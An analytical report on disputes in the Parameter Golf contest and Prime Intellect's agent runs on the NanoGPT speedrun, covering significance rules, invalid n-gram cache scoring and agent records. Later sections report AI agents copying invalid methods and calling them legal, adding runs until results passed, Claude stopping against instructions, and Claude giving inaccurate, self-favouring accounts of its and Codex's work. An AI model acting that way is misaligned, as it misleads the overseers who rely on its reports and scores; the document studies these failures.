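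Cocohearts at first left 1855 out of the replacement update because its p-value was 0.325. Codemath3000 added three runs by another entrant, okezue, who had reproduced the result independently. The six runs averaged 1.060755 BPB, against 1.06145 for the previous record. Codemath3000 used Welch's t-test, which allows for noise in both sets of runs, and got a t of 1.27 and a p-value of 0.127. Cocohearts accepted this and made 1855 the new leader. A later comparison gave a p-value of 0.188, still below the cutoff. The difference was about 0.0015 nats, so 1855 would probably not have met the published rule however many seeds were run.

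Cocohearts merged the replacement on 29 April, after several more changes. It included 1787 after all, although nobody had ruled on the timing question in that entry's thread. It left out 1518 and 1584 and kept 1529. Aiden's 1797 was still excluded from the table, but the corrected entries credited it. Cocohearts now attributed the exclusion of 1797 to the p-value cutoff instead of validity or provenance, the reasons given in the first proposal.

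The steps had become small by the last rows of the new table. The gains in nats below use the ratio from nprime06's entry.

| Pull request | Entrant | BPB | Gain over previous row (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1736 | dexhunter (Aiden) | 1.06549 | 0.0050 |
| 1769 | dexhunter (Aiden) | 1.06453 | 0.0021 |
| 1787 | nprime06 | 1.06335 | 0.0026 |
| 1851, with runs from 1868 | aquariouseworkman | 1.06145 | 0.0042 |
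| 1855 | codemath3000 | 1.06108 | 0.0008 |

None of these entries could have passed the published test against the row before it. Even 1736 only equalled the margin, and the test required showing at p < 0.01 that the true improvement exceeded it. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the entrants, because the steps look small only when the maintainers compare each entry with a still-unaccepted one that another entrant had posted days or hours earlier. When Aiden submitted 1736, the official best was still 1.0810, and 1736 beat that by about seven times the margin.

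### The audit after the deadline

The maintainers checked the last entries after the contest closed on 1 May. Cocohearts reviewed 192 pull requests with several Codex graders running in parallel, then put the entries that passed in chronological order.

This process missed a serious error in pull request 2130, which the first draft of the results included with a claimed score of 1.05670. Leon2k2k2k noticed in its log that the training data consisted of 1,499 files instead of the standard 80. The larger number meant that the entrant had prepared the data with a faulty default setting, which put 40,000 of the 50,000 validation documents into the training set. Cocohearts had already excluded entry 2018 for the same reason, and now removed 2130 too.

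Leon2k2k2k's own checks were not always right. *Record*, a submission by H1cSuNtDr4C0n3S, links to the audit that had named Aiden's 1736. That audit listed 25 of 34 related entries as contaminated, including 1769, 1787 and 1855 from the official table. A day later, after looking at logs, which record the data a run used, leon2k2k2k cleared two other listed entries, 1945 and 1953, and described 1855 as using the standard data.

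The winning entry caused a different dispute. Codemath3000 had opened six pull requests shortly before the deadline, finished the runs afterwards, and closed all but #2135. Andrewbaggio1 objected that this meant choosing an entry after seeing the results, and that anyone could file a batch of untested variants at the deadline and keep the best. Codemath3000 replied that the six versions combined two known settings with two existing entries, and that such a small search was very unlikely to produce a winner by luck.

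Picking the best of several versions can still inflate a score slightly through luck. If six versions are equally good and each has a three-seed mean with a standard error of 0.0004 BPB, the best will appear about 0.0005 better than it is. That is more than submission 1855's margin over the previous record. But submission 2135 beat the best earlier verified score by about 0.0015, so selection probably explains only part of its lead. Cocohearts accepted 2135 under a grace policy for code that entrants had submitted before the deadline and tested later.

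### How much single techniques added

Paudel and Sheshappanavar tried to draw general lessons from the full set of pull requests. They found usable scores for 1,478 submissions. They used a language model to help with the 481 that had no score on the leaderboard or in the standard data file. It confirmed 135 scores, corrected 14 and rejected 240 as invalid, while the other 92 submissions had no score to recover. Excluding scores below 0.9 BPB left 1,430 submissions.

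A manual check of 70 submissions found one error in extracting the score. This shows that the scores were copied accurately, but OpenAI had verified only about 4% of the final set.

For each of 84 techniques, the authors calculated:

gain = mean BPB of submissions without the technique − mean BPB of submissions with it

By this measure, GPTQ compression gained 0.155 BPB, and the simpler change of compressing the file with Brotli gained 0.149. These gains cannot be separate contributions, because the gains of ten highly ranked techniques add up to 1.53 BPB, about nine times the contest's entire improvement.

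Most gains disappeared among the 429 submissions below 1.10 BPB, and those for GPTQ and Brotli became slightly negative. N-gram backoff still had a gain of 0.080 (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.10), and the authors conclude that it improved even competitive submissions.

That conclusion is doubtful. The submissions without n-gram backoff in this group all scored below 1.10, so a gain of 0.080 means those with it averaged below 1.02. The average n-gram backoff entry therefore claimed a much better score than 1.058, the best that OpenAI verified before the deadline. The paper's cutoff of 0.9 would not remove a faulty entry that claimed 1.0.

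Two of the four techniques with smaller but significant gains have similar problems. One is a byte-level mixture with an older compression method. Cocohearts excluded entries that used it, classing them as invalid or conditional. The other is Gated DeltaNet, an alternative to attention. According to notes linked from alertcat's entry, one Gated DeltaNet submission had a claimed score of 1.00995 BPB, but Aiden's account found a scoring bug and put the true figure at about 1.189. In a dataset made mostly of unverified claims, a technique can stand out because it works or because it makes scoring errors more likely. According to the paper, only controlled experiments that switch a single technique on and off could establish its effect.

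### What a merged entry certifies

Merging adds an entry's code to the repository, but the maintainers edit the leaderboard table separately, by hand. In the thread under cocohearts's final update, CiprianFlorin-Ifrim complained that an experimental entry accepted over a month earlier had never appeared on the leaderboard for such entries, and said that the maintainers had skipped many pull requests numbered below 1400. An entry's absence from the table is therefore weak evidence that it was not a record.

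OpenAI later said it had reproduced every record-track entry, a much stronger assurance than the FAQ had offered. But it did not publish the scores from its reruns, so other researchers cannot see how closely they matched the submitted ones. The public evidence varies between entries. For entry 1855, okezue got 1.05965 with seed 42, compared with the submitted 1.05989, and the two sets of three runs also agreed within the noise. For entry 2014, codemath3000 reported that many people on the contest's Discord server had questioned whether the result was reproducible. The maintainers kept the entry on the leaderboard without publishing a rerun.

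An entry could also be accepted with a known objection unresolved. Before its main evaluation, entry 1530 ran a warm-up that updated the model on validation text. Aiden's account and msisovic both flagged this. Samacqua replied that the effect was within the normal variation between runs and offered a fix, but codemath3000 found that the merged code still used the validation text. The entry remained on the leaderboard.

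The overall progress in April is much more certain than the individual steps. Entrants lowered the best score by 0.020 BPB, from the old official best of 1.0810 to 1.0611 in pull request 1855, nearly nine times the required margin. The number of records each entrant holds depends far more on the threshold than this overall gain does. The leaderboard note in CodeSOTA's *Clickable claim · C-PG-1514* (2026) gives one of Aiden's records, pull request 1514, a p-value of 0.020, which is above the published limit.

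A strict rule might not have hurt Aiden's standing. If the maintainers had applied it from Aiden's 1626 onwards, romeerp's 1729 would probably have failed, because it improved the score by only 0.0041 BPB. They would then have compared Aiden's 1736 with an older, weaker record, and its improvement of 0.0064 BPB would have been enough. Of the four later entries in the table, probably only 1855 would have passed, and only with okezue's extra runs. Aiden would have lost the record for 1769, and nprime06 and aquariouseworkman would have lost theirs.

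## Record scores that could be reproduced and were still invalid

In the last week of March 2026, several Parameter Golf entrants claimed scores of about a tenth of the official best, and one claimed a score of almost zero. Their results barely varied between seeds, so they would have easily passed the published significance rule, but their programs calculated the scores incorrectly. Entrants and AI agents copied the method from one another for days before the organisers began closing the entries.

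### Caches built from the test text

The entries used an n-gram cache, a table of how often short sequences of tokens have occurred in the validation text so far. If "cookies" followed "accept all" in nine of ten earlier cases, the cache gives "cookies" a probability of 0.9 the next time. The program blends this probability with the neural model's prediction. It builds the table during evaluation, so the table takes up no space in the 16 MB file.

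The idea is reasonable because web pages repeat a lot of text. In pull request 880, RoyiRa added a cache for sequences of 16 to 48 tokens to catch cookie banners, menus and legal notices.

An AI agent produced one of the most influential versions. The entrant lukacf opened pull request 702 on 25 March and described it as "100% autonomous research". The agent had gone from its first hypothesis to a submission in 12 experiments. It extended an earlier cache of five-token sequences in two ways:

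- **Backoff:** if a five-token sequence had no match, the program tried four tokens, then three, then two.
- **Variable weight:** the cache got between 5% and 40% of the weight in the blend, and more when the neural model was uncertain.

The entry averaged 1.0243 BPB over three seeds, compared with 1.1159 for the same model without the cache. Lukacf then did four more runs with a simpler compression method, which averaged 1.0251, and concluded that the gain was robust. But both sets of runs calculated the cache's probabilities the same way, so their agreement could not reveal a mistake in that calculation.

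### From 1.02 to almost zero in two days

Other entrants quickly adopted the method. On 25 March Asukabot0, with Claude as co-author, added both extensions to another program and raised the longest sequence to seven tokens. By the next day himanshudongre had claimed 0.1434 BPB in pull request 846, aamodbhatt 0.1181 in pull request 868, and RoyiRa 0.1003 in pull request 880.

OpenAI's list of pull requests for 27 March includes claims of 0.0881, 0.0804, 0.0274 and 0.0165 bits per byte. The lowest claim, 0.00000035, came from himanalot in pull request 959. At that rate, a million bytes of web text would take about a third of a bit to encode. Himanalot had ticked all 11 items on the entry's checklist.

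Aiden's account also claimed a record of 1.0722 BPB that day in pull request 953, whose title mentions test-time training but no n-gram cache. The maintainers evidently did not accept the record, since the official best was still 1.0810 in late April, but the list does not include a reason.

On 27 March valerio-oai, one of the maintainers, ruled against the caches in a comment on pull request 779, and closed pull requests 846, 868 and 880 at around the same time. There were two separate faults behind these closures, and some entries had both.

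### Scoring the same text twice

Himanshudongre's program scored the validation text in 63 chunks. The cache was empty at the start, so the first chunk came out at 1.15 bits per byte, while the last came out at 0.12. The program therefore scored the first 15 chunks again with the full cache.

By then the cache contained those chunks. Suppose a 12-token sequence occurs only once in the text. On the first pass, the cache has no record of it. On the second pass, the cache has exactly one record of what follows the first 11 tokens, and that record is the correct answer.

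In the discussion of pull request 846, another entrant, MatoTeziTanka, pointed out that the new scores for early chunks would depend on text that came later. Himanshudongre replied that the neural model did not change between passes and the table held only frequencies. He compared the second pass to rereading a book's first chapter after finishing the book. MatoTeziTanka called the analogy fair and left the decision to the maintainers. The analogy is a poor defence, however, because someone who has read a chapter can recall it without having been able to predict it. Valerio-oai closed the entry because the second pass evaluated tokens that the program had already trained on.

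The maintainers had dealt with a related method a few days earlier. In pull request 573, Sarimsaljook ran test-time training over the validation text three times, each from a different starting point. For each token, the program kept the best of the three scores. The claimed result was 1.0523 BPB.

Sarimsaljook argued that each pass scored every token before training on it, so all three scores were legal. Andrew-medrano objected that the program chose between predictions after seeing which one was best. Suppose two models predict a fair coin, one always giving heads a probability of 0.9 and the other always giving tails 0.9. A program that keeps the better prediction after each flip would report 0.15 bits per flip, although nobody can average below 1 bit per flip when predicting a fair coin.

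Sarimsaljook compared the method with sliding-window evaluation, which also runs the model over the same tokens several times. But andrew-medrano pointed out that a sliding window fixes in advance which run supplies each token's score. Valerio-oai agreed that the submission was invalid and said it amounted to training on the evaluation set.

### Probabilities that add up to more than one

The probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to one, so a model can raise the probability of one token only by lowering others, and a wrong guess worsens its score. The ruling on pull request 779 concerned caches that did not satisfy this constraint.

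Suppose there are four possible tokens, and a program assigns 0.9 to whichever one proves correct:

| Next token | Probability if it proves correct | Normalised probability |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.25 |
| D | 0.9 | 0.25 |
| Total | 3.6 | 1 |
| Reported cost | 0.15 bits | 2 bits |

The program gives each of the four possible tokens a probability of 0.9, so the probabilities add up to 3.6 instead of 1. Its score is therefore −log₂ 0.9, or 0.15 bits per token, which looks like almost perfect prediction. Dividing each value by 3.6 gives 0.25, or 2 bits per token, the same score as a blind guess among four tokens.

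The caches in the contest did something similar with a hash table. There are too many possible sequences to store separately, so a hash function assigns each one to a numbered bucket, and unrelated sequences often share a bucket. The programs kept one table of counts for contexts and another for contexts combined with the next token. To score a position, they used the correct token to find a bucket in the second table, then compared its count with the context's count in the first. In a review of pull request 702, MatoTeziTanka traced this step to a single line of code.

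Every scoring program has to read off the probability of the correct token, so that alone is no fault. The trouble was that these programs never calculated what the other tokens would have received. Notes by newjordan, linked from pull request 880, give a typical formula:

probability = (pair count + 2 × model's probability) / (context count + 2)

Suppose each table has 4 million buckets and the program has recorded 60 million positions. The average bucket in either table then holds 15 counts, mostly from unrelated text. If the neural model gave the correct token a probability of 0.01, the formula gives:

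(15 + 0.02) / (15 + 2) = 0.88

The reported loss falls from 6.6 bits to 0.18. But with a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens and similar counts in every bucket, the formula would give every token nearly the same value, and these values would sum to about 904 instead of 1. After normalisation, the correct token has a probability of about 1 in 1,024, which is a loss of 10 bits. The cache in this example greatly improves the reported score even though it contains no useful information.

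Formulas of this type, known as Dirichlet smoothing, produce probabilities that add up to one only if the context count equals the sum of the counts for all possible next tokens. In the example, the context count is 15 and that sum is 15,360. Some entrants argued that such formulas always produce proper probabilities. Dentity007's notes on pull request 948 record Robert-Sneiderman's support for this view and abaybektursun's correct objection that shared buckets made the counts invalid.

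Lukacf had made a similar assumption in the notes to 702, describing the blend of model and cache as a proper distribution. The blend is a weighted average of two sets of probabilities, so it adds up to one only if both sets do.

An early clue was that smaller tables with more collisions could give better scores, as abaybektursun reported in *RFC*. A cache that worked by remembering text should get worse when it confuses more sequences. Abaybektursun explained that collisions pushed more counts over the minimum the program required before using the cache.

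### A claimed 0.3922 became 1.5134

One entrant partly fixed the problem. Idan3011 (2026), in *[Closed] Phrase Cache + N-gram Backoff + EMA-GPU (val_bpb=0.2722)*, the write-up of pull request 972, listed 11 versions of a program. The claimed score fell from 1.1855 BPB in the first to 0.2722 in the tenth. For the eleventh, Idan3011 looked up the counts for all 1,024 tokens instead of only the correct one. The score rose by 0.12 to 0.3922, and Idan3011 attributed that much of the earlier gain to collisions.

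The new version still divided by the context count instead of the sum of the 1,024 counts. AnirudhRahul corrected the denominator and reran the program the same day, using the AI coding tool Cursor. The result was 1.5134 BPB.

This was much worse than the neural model's score of 1.1478 without the cache. The program gave the model and the cache equal weight, so even a useless cache could at most halve the probability of the correct token, which would add one bit per token. The actual increase was 0.366 BPB, or about 0.88 bits per token at about 2.4 bytes per token, so the corrected cache was close to useless.

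Idan3011 closed the entry within hours. Its compliance list had described its probabilities as normalised, but a later note on the page attributes the gains to a denominator error and puts the corrected score between roughly 1.23 and 1.51 BPB. Even 1.23 is slightly worse than the contest's starting point of 1.2244.

### Repeated runs could not expose the error

The three seeds in pull request 880 scored 0.1003, 0.1002 and 0.1003. Dentity007's three runs in pull request 948 had a standard deviation of 0.0000057 BPB, less than a hundredth of the typical variation between seeds in the contest.

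The fault itself caused this close agreement. The seed affects the neural model, but the cache depends on the validation text, which is the same in every run. In Aamodbhatt's figures in pull request 868, the standard deviation was 0.00064 BPB without the cache and 0.00004 with it, because the cache determined almost all of the score.

Anyone who reran these programs would probably have got the same numbers. To find the error, someone had to read the scoring code or calculate the probabilities differently.

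### Why score-first test-time training was allowed

The maintainers allowed programs to learn from the validation text during evaluation if the programs scored each passage before training on it. In pull request 77, which OpenAI highlighted as a valid example, samacqua's program trained a small set of extra weights added to the model (LoRA weights) and reset them at the start of each document.

Bits per byte measures how many bits it takes to encode each byte of the text, so a valid method should let a receiver with the same program decode the text from start to finish. Score-first training meets this condition, unlike the closed entries, because the receiver can decode a passage, train on it in exactly the same way and go on to the next.

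| Method | What the receiver would need in advance | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Score-first training (77) | Nothing beyond the program | Allowed |
| Best of several passes (573) | Which pass will do best on each token | Closed |
| Second pass with a full cache (846, 868) | The text it is trying to decode | Closed |
| Correct token in the lookup (779, 880) | The next token | Closed |

An n-gram cache can satisfy the same test. MatoTeziTanka's review of pull request 702 mentions a legal design, suggested by valerio-oai, that looks up only the context and then uses the stored counts to adjust the probability of every token in the vocabulary. The ban therefore covered a way of calculating probabilities, and still allowed n-gram models that calculated them properly.

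### How the method spread

OpenAI saw agents copy invalid ideas from high-scoring entries, and notes that entrants attached to their code show how this happened.

On 26 March sunnypatneedi updated project notes that link to a Claude session. The notes, which appear under pull request 868, listed that pull request's two-pass method as "likely legal" and put n-gram caches ahead of work on the model's architecture. The next day's update added two more extreme entries, with claimed scores of 0.0274 and 0.0881. The project had changed direction because of the low scores before any maintainer had ruled on them.

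Closing an entry did not always stop others from copying it. On 28 March, after valerio-oai rejected pull request 880, newjordan and Claude added its phrase cache to their own program and described it as "proven" and "legal". But Brunner-concepts, also working with Claude, recorded on 29 March that the organisers had closed all the cache entries the project was following, and switched to accepted entries.

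Mintlify's *What exactly counts toward the 16MB artifact size?*, a page of the contest's FAQ, told entrants to raise objections on the relevant pull request, so an agent that copied the code without reading the discussion could easily miss those objections.

In April MatoTeziTanka used a pattern-matching program to search code for the faulty line, then posted reviews drafted from a template. The notes linked from pull request 702 list about ten other entries with the same construction and name lukacf's work as the source. The review itself lists 18 entries as closed under the ruling, including 702, which was still open. MatoTeziTanka found that entries resubmitted without the cache scored about 1.10 to 1.15 BPB.

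Citations from those copies would raise a contributor's PR h-index as much as citations of sound work. Invalid claims can also survive in later research. Paudel and Sheshappanavar found n-gram caches in 218 submissions, but the score of 1.0243 BPB claimed in submission 702 would pass their cutoff of 0.9 BPB.

### Was the ban retroactive?

Some entrants had spent their own money on methods they believed were legal. On 27 March, the organisers "retroactively banned n-gram caching", as Maio put it in *Return to the Competition*. Maio, an independent consultant, had just published an article about reaching 0.9642 BPB with such a cache, and had five dollars of computing credit left.

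The complaint has some force, because the maintainers had let people build on the method while they decided whether to allow it. Entrants in several disputes quoted the contest's statement that evaluation methods were unrestricted. Dentity007 also reports, in the discussion of pull request 948, that valerio-oai had been "leaning toward legal" on 26 March, the day before the ruling on 779.

But the grounds for the ban already existed. The rules allowed training only on tokens that the program had already evaluated, and valerio-oai had applied them to multi-pass scoring in pull request 573. When closing pull request 880, the maintainer objected that the hashed caches did not renormalise correctly and looked ahead to the correct token. Probabilities that add up to 904 instead of 1 do not give a valid score in bits per byte under any rule. The organisers could fairly reject such a score even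 if they had not foreseen the method.

Maio may have a better case than most. In notes under pull request 702, MatoTeziTanka describes the n-gram code in Maio's entry as clean but identifies time as the obstacle, because the n-gram stage took about 14.9 minutes and the evaluation limit was 10. Whether the entry broke that limit depended on a ruling that the maintainers had not yet given in mid-April.

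The decision also left at least one case unsettled. Dentity007 asked about entry 948 on 2 April and had received no answer by 13 April. MatoTeziTanka had found the same faulty lookup in its code, but dentity007 considered the question open and left the entry up, promising to withdraw it if the maintainers ruled against it.

### The same problem in a different form

By early April entrants had moved on to SLOT, a method that leaves the model unchanged but fits a small set of corrections to each stretch of text. In the standard version, the program fitted the corrections to the same tokens it then scored. Maio reached 0.7406 BPB this way, and another entrant copied the code, improved the compression and claimed 0.7271.

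An entrant exposed the flaw with a simple test in pull request 1240. Changing one of the correct tokens changed the predictions at other positions, which should not happen if each prediction depends only on earlier text. The test doesn't require knowing where in the code the leak is, so it can catch faults that a search for one particular line would miss.

Maio then wrote a version that fitted the corrections only to tokens it had already scored. It averaged 1.1775 BPB, while the model without SLOT scored 1.1602. Lower scores are better, so by these figures the legal version made the model slightly worse, although Maio describes the 0.017 difference as an improvement.

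Maio had already held back a more aggressive version that reached 0.6633 on one seed, out of concern that it was memorising the test text. In April MatoTeziTanka reviewed six entries that used standard SLOT and recommended closing two and holding the other four until the maintainers ruled on the method. Paudel and Sheshappanavar found the method in 242 submissions, but no score below 1.0 among those that OpenAI had verified.

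## Claude and Codex agents in the NanoGPT speedrun

In the two weeks before 14 May 2026, two commercial coding agents cut the number of training steps on the speedrun's optimizer track to 2,930, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry at the time. Prime Intellect ran the agents on idle processors in its own cluster and published their notes and training logs, including those from thousands of failed runs. These records are more complete than those of most contest entries, so they provide better evidence of how an agent reached its score and how reliably it described its own work.

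### Two agents and 10,428 runs

The two agents were Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5. Research engineer Bakouch (2026) explained in the talk *the era of (auto) research* that a full training run took 15 to 20 minutes.

Prime Intellect's *Autonomous Speedrunning Experiment*, the project's public archive, contains 10,428 runs. The runs used about 14,000 H200 GPU-hours, an average of 1.3 per run. If every run used a whole node of eight GPUs, a complete run would have taken 2 to 2.7 GPU-hours, so the agents must have stopped many runs early. Prime Intellect noticed that Codex often stopped runs before the learning rate had come down. Much of the improvement in loss typically comes in that last phase of training, so stopping before then can make a good method look bad.

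The company went through four versions of the harness, which it treated as separate waves:

| Wave | What the agents started from | Claude: runs, best steps | Codex: runs, best steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | The benchmark and public entries | 605 runs, 3,100 | 2,165 runs, 3,296, then 3,205 |
| Novelty | The same, but only new ideas allowed | 81 runs, no gain | 254 runs, no gain |
| v2 | Results and ideas from both earlier waves | 459 runs, 3,040 | 2,729 runs, 3,037 |
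| v3 | v2 results and newer public entries | 1,059 runs, 2,930 | 3,076 runs, 2,950 |

Codex has two scores for v1 because the agents exchanged notes on their best directions near the end of that wave. Codex beat the best public record at the start, 3,225 steps, only after the exchange.

Codex made almost four times as many runs as Claude and used 7.5 times as many tokens, but its best result was 20 steps worse. The difference may have little to do with the models, because Prime Intellect pruned Claude's last version especially thoroughly, removing one component at a time and checking whether the score suffered. Some components were harmful, and removing them saved about 20 steps. The agents seldom pruned unprompted and tended to keep adding methods. Prime Intellect thanks Keller Jordan, who created the track, for reminding it to prune early.

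### A claimed record

Prime Intellect announced in its post that Opus "now holds the record at 2930 steps", and according to the archive, the company submitted the record configurations as pull requests. Neither document says whether a maintainer accepted them. Jordan discussed the experiment with the team, but that doesn't amount to accepting its result, so 2,930 is best treated as a claimed score.

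Other entrants soon did better. In August, *A Physical Response-and-Memory Model for Muon Optimization* named pull request 328 as the leaderboard record and compared its method with that entry's logs. The logs came from an Nvidia A40, an older and slower processor than the H200s Prime Intellect's agents used, so the entry was probably not theirs.

### How much the agents did alone

Staff intervened about 100 times, or roughly seven times a day. A monitoring agent later took over the routine questions about progress, but a few of the other interventions greatly affected the result. For example, although the agents had instructions from the start to keep improving on each new record, they treated the reference optimizer's 3,500 steps as the target to beat until someone corrected them.

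Claude also kept stopping. In the first wave it spent about 22 hours idle after deciding it had finished, although its instructions were to start a research subagent whenever it ran out of ideas. According to the log of one evening, it ended the loop and resumed several times in four hours. At hour 47 it declared the search "exhausted" and waited for two and a half hours, until a staff member wrote "let's keep the loop running". Bakouch estimates that Claude was idle for a third of the time. Codex hardly ever stopped, but it could spend hours adjusting the same few settings.

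A restart also gave Claude one of its most important methods. Muon, the track's reference optimizer, adjusts each proposed change to a weight matrix so that it has about the same strength in every direction. Other entrants had published many variants of this step:

- **NorMuon** rescales the rows of the matrix after the adjustment.
- **MuonEq** rescales before it.
- **Contra-Muon**, by the entrant nilin, makes a further change afterwards.

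When Claude restarted after one of its stops, it fetched nilin's pull request 275 and two related repositories. Neither agent reliably checked for new public entries while running, so Codex did not get the method at that point. Prime Intellect calls this an unfair advantage. Claude's lead of almost 200 steps in the first wave is therefore partly due to the timing of its stop and restart.

By mid-May, human entrants had overtaken both agents. A day or two before publishing, the company restarted the agents with the latest public entries, and this last round produced the 2,930-step result. Claude's final version used Contra-Muon for the first 2,500 steps and SOAP, another published optimizer, for part of the network. Like Aiden in Parameter Golf, the agents mostly combined and tuned other people's methods.

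"Autonomous" fairly describes the thousands of individual experiments, since nobody at Prime Intellect chose them one by one. It is much less accurate for the project as a whole, because people decided when to keep a search going, when to bring in new outside work and when to simplify the result.

### Runs that allowed only new ideas

In the novelty wave, every idea had to pass a check that it was more than a known method or a change of settings. Neither agent made any of the ideas work or improved on the baseline. The company published the ideas.

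The novelty wave is weaker evidence than it seems because it had only 335 runs, about 3% of the total, while Codex alone needed over 2,000 runs to beat the public record in the first wave. The agents also tested new optimizers carelessly. They often kept the learning rate tuned for the old optimizer and adjusted only the settings specific to the new one, which can make a good method look bad. Prime Intellect suspects that the agents abandoned some promising directions too early.

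It is also a harder test than human entrants face, because humans are allowed to submit a well-tuned combination of known methods. Still, Bakouch had expected the agents to invent an optimizer and reported that they had not. In later runs, the agents combined ideas from different papers and made small improvements to known methods.

### Errors in the agents' reports

Prime Intellect used Claude to analyse the experiment and help write about it, and several of Claude's statements were wrong. For example, Claude wrote that Codex had done no multi-seed reproductions (reruns of a promising result with other seeds) in the novelty wave. Codex had done some, but Claude missed them because it searched for file names ending in s1, s2 or s3, while Codex had used endings such as seed1234. After a member of staff objected, Claude looked again and found them.

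A monitoring agent, also Claude, made a larger error. It reported best results of 2,950 steps for Claude and 3,027 for Codex, but Codex had a statistically valid result at 2,949. The monitor left that result out because Codex had not yet committed it (saved it to the project's official history). Nobody had told the monitor to ignore uncommitted runs, and it included some of Claude's uncommitted runs in the same report.

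Claude was also reluctant to describe its idle time as a failure. In one draft, it wrote that no compute was wasted because it was only waiting for the user to come back. A waiting agent doesn't occupy a processor, but the project was meant to put idle processors to work, and Claude had instructions not to wait.

The thank-you note that the company asked Claude to write for other entrants also needs checking. It describes nilin's Contra-Muon, Soft-Muon and radial damping as the backbone of the last wave's code, but the final, pruned version of that code had Soft-Muon switched off.

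Prime Intellect concludes that Claude tends to overrate its own work and underrate Codex's, though it describes this part of its analysis as "mostly vibe". Most of the errors favour Claude, but each has an ordinary explanation, such as a bad search pattern, and the company did not run the obvious comparison of asking Codex to report on Claude. The examples are good evidence that an agent's summary can be badly wrong about facts in files it can access, but much weaker evidence of systematic favouritism.

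### What outsiders can check in the logs

The archive makes errors like these easy to find. Its table has one row per run, with the final loss and the step at which the loss reached 3.28. Each row leads to a training log and, for most runs, the exact code. Only 57 of 10,485 runs are missing from the export. To test Claude's statement about Codex, a reader can list Codex's runs in the novelty wave and look for scripts that differ only in their seed.

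A reader can also recalculate whether a claimed result passes the track's test and count how many attempts preceded it. The number of attempts matters because a worthless change has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing by luck. If an agent independently tested 200 worthless changes, the chance that at least one would pass is 1 − 0.999^200, or about 18%. A pull request with only the winning logs would not show how many attempts came before it.

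The logs are still the company's own files, and only a rerun can confirm that the code produces the scores. Eight full reruns would take 16 to 21 hours of H200 time, which is little by research standards and about 0.1% of what the experiment used.

### Eighteen models without internet access

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August, covers a larger and more controlled experiment on the same track. The experiment comprised 153 runs with 18 models, each on a node of eight H200s. The agents had no internet access, partly because the company suspected that reading other people's pull requests had kept the earlier agents from having their own ideas. They started from a tuned version of Muon that needed 3,290 steps under the company's rules.

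Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* lists each model's best result. These are six of the entries:

| Model | Harness | Steps after 24 hours | Best | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Claude Code | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 |
| Opus 5 | Claude Code | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 | Prime Agent | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 |
| Kimi K3 | Kimi Code | 3,135 | 2,974 | 5.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 |
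| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 |

The last row suggests how much public entries had helped in May. GPT-5.5 reached 2,950 steps that month with internet access and Claude's notes, but in August, without them, it improved on the baseline by only 56 steps. The comparison is rough, because the August run lasted about a day and the May experiment two weeks. But Fable 5, a newer Anthropic model, beat the May result by 204 steps with no outside help beyond its training.

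None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method, so access to pull requests was not the main reason for the lack of novelty in May. Most models found similar ideas, and the company attributes the gaps between models to how well they ran experiments. Weaker models rejected a whole family of methods after one bad seed, or blamed the method for a crash that their own code had caused. Grok 4.5 lost a useful technique twice this way. Stronger models retested methods that had failed earlier after changing other parts of the code, and removed components that had stopped helping. Fable 5 gained 31 steps from one such retest late in its run.

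In the better runs, the agents also took more care over noise. The instructions' estimate of the variation between seeds was slightly too high. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agent measured this variation itself, and these were mostly the runs that did best. In 42, the agent also discovered that repeating the same code with the same seed gives slightly different losses, because the processors' arithmetic is not perfectly repeatable. This variation is much smaller than the variation between seeds, so an agent can detect smaller improvements by comparing two versions of its code on the same seed.

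Kimi K3 provides an example of a careful test with a negative result. Muon's adjustment step repeatedly applies a formula to each singular value x, which is the strength of the proposed change in one direction:

x → ax + bx³ + cx⁵

The aim is to bring every x close to 1. For example, with a = 2, b = −1.5 and c = 0.5, a value of 0.5 becomes 0.83 after one step and 0.999 after two. Kimi K3 was working with faster but rougher coefficients, which left the values between 0.68 and 1.13. It searched for better ones on a small numerical model and found a set that brought every value within 0.001 of 1. When it trained the language model with the new coefficients, the loss got slightly worse, going from 3.2868 to 3.2890. Two runs with different seeds could easily differ by that much, but there was no sign of the improvement that the theory suggested.

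*Prime Agent* (2026), a paper on the company's own harness, finds that models do more of this kind of side experiment when they work in a persistent programming session. DeepSeek V4 Pro did about six times as many per training run with Prime Agent as with Claude Code. The effect on records is less clear. Kimi K3 did 44 steps better with Prime Agent than with Kimi Code, but two runs of the same model with the same harness typically differed by about 54 steps after a day.

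That variation makes the order of neighbouring models in the table unreliable. The company also usually started at least three runs per model, compared them after about 24 hours and continued only the most promising one. The results therefore reflect good runs, and a model's typical result would be worse.

### A fixed bar and a moving baseline

The August experiment had a stricter procedure for accepting a score. To claim a record, an agent had to run a script that trained its code on eight fixed seeds. The average loss had to be below 3.27859, which is what the track's own formula requires for eight runs:

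3.28 − 0.004 / √8 = 3.27859

Prime Intellect's main change was to fix the number of runs. The track's rule lets entrants choose this number, and Prime Intellect says that agents abused this freedom in earlier experiments. Claude's May result at 2,950 steps used 31 runs and had a margin of 0.00439. If that margin is the left side of the track's formula, the average loss was about 3.2792, which would not meet the eight-run threshold. Codex's result at 2,949 steps averaged about 3.2784 over eight runs and would meet it.

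Using many runs is legitimate if the entrant sets the number beforehand, but an agent that keeps adding runs until the combined result passes gets many chances to pass by luck.

The new bar also changed the baseline's step count. The leaderboard lists the tuned Muon entry at 3,250 steps. *Hybrid Momentum Methods for Optimizing Deep Learning Models* (2026) reports that the entry's ten public runs had an average validation loss of 3.27866, with a standard deviation of 0.00134. The entry passes because ten runs must average 3.27874 or lower, but eight runs with the same average would narrowly fail. Prime Intellect, using its own procedure, found that the baseline needed 3,290 steps.

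An extra 40 steps seems a lot for a shortfall of 0.00007. The choice of seeds is a likely reason, because an eight-run average has a standard error of about 0.0005, seven times the shortfall. Correct tests of the same code can therefore give different step counts, so small differences between the company's results and the public leaderboard mean little.

This affects the headline comparison with humans. Prime Intellect calculates that Fable 5 closed 81.7% of the gap between the baseline and the human record:

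(3,290 − 2,726) / (3,290 − 2,600) = 81.7%

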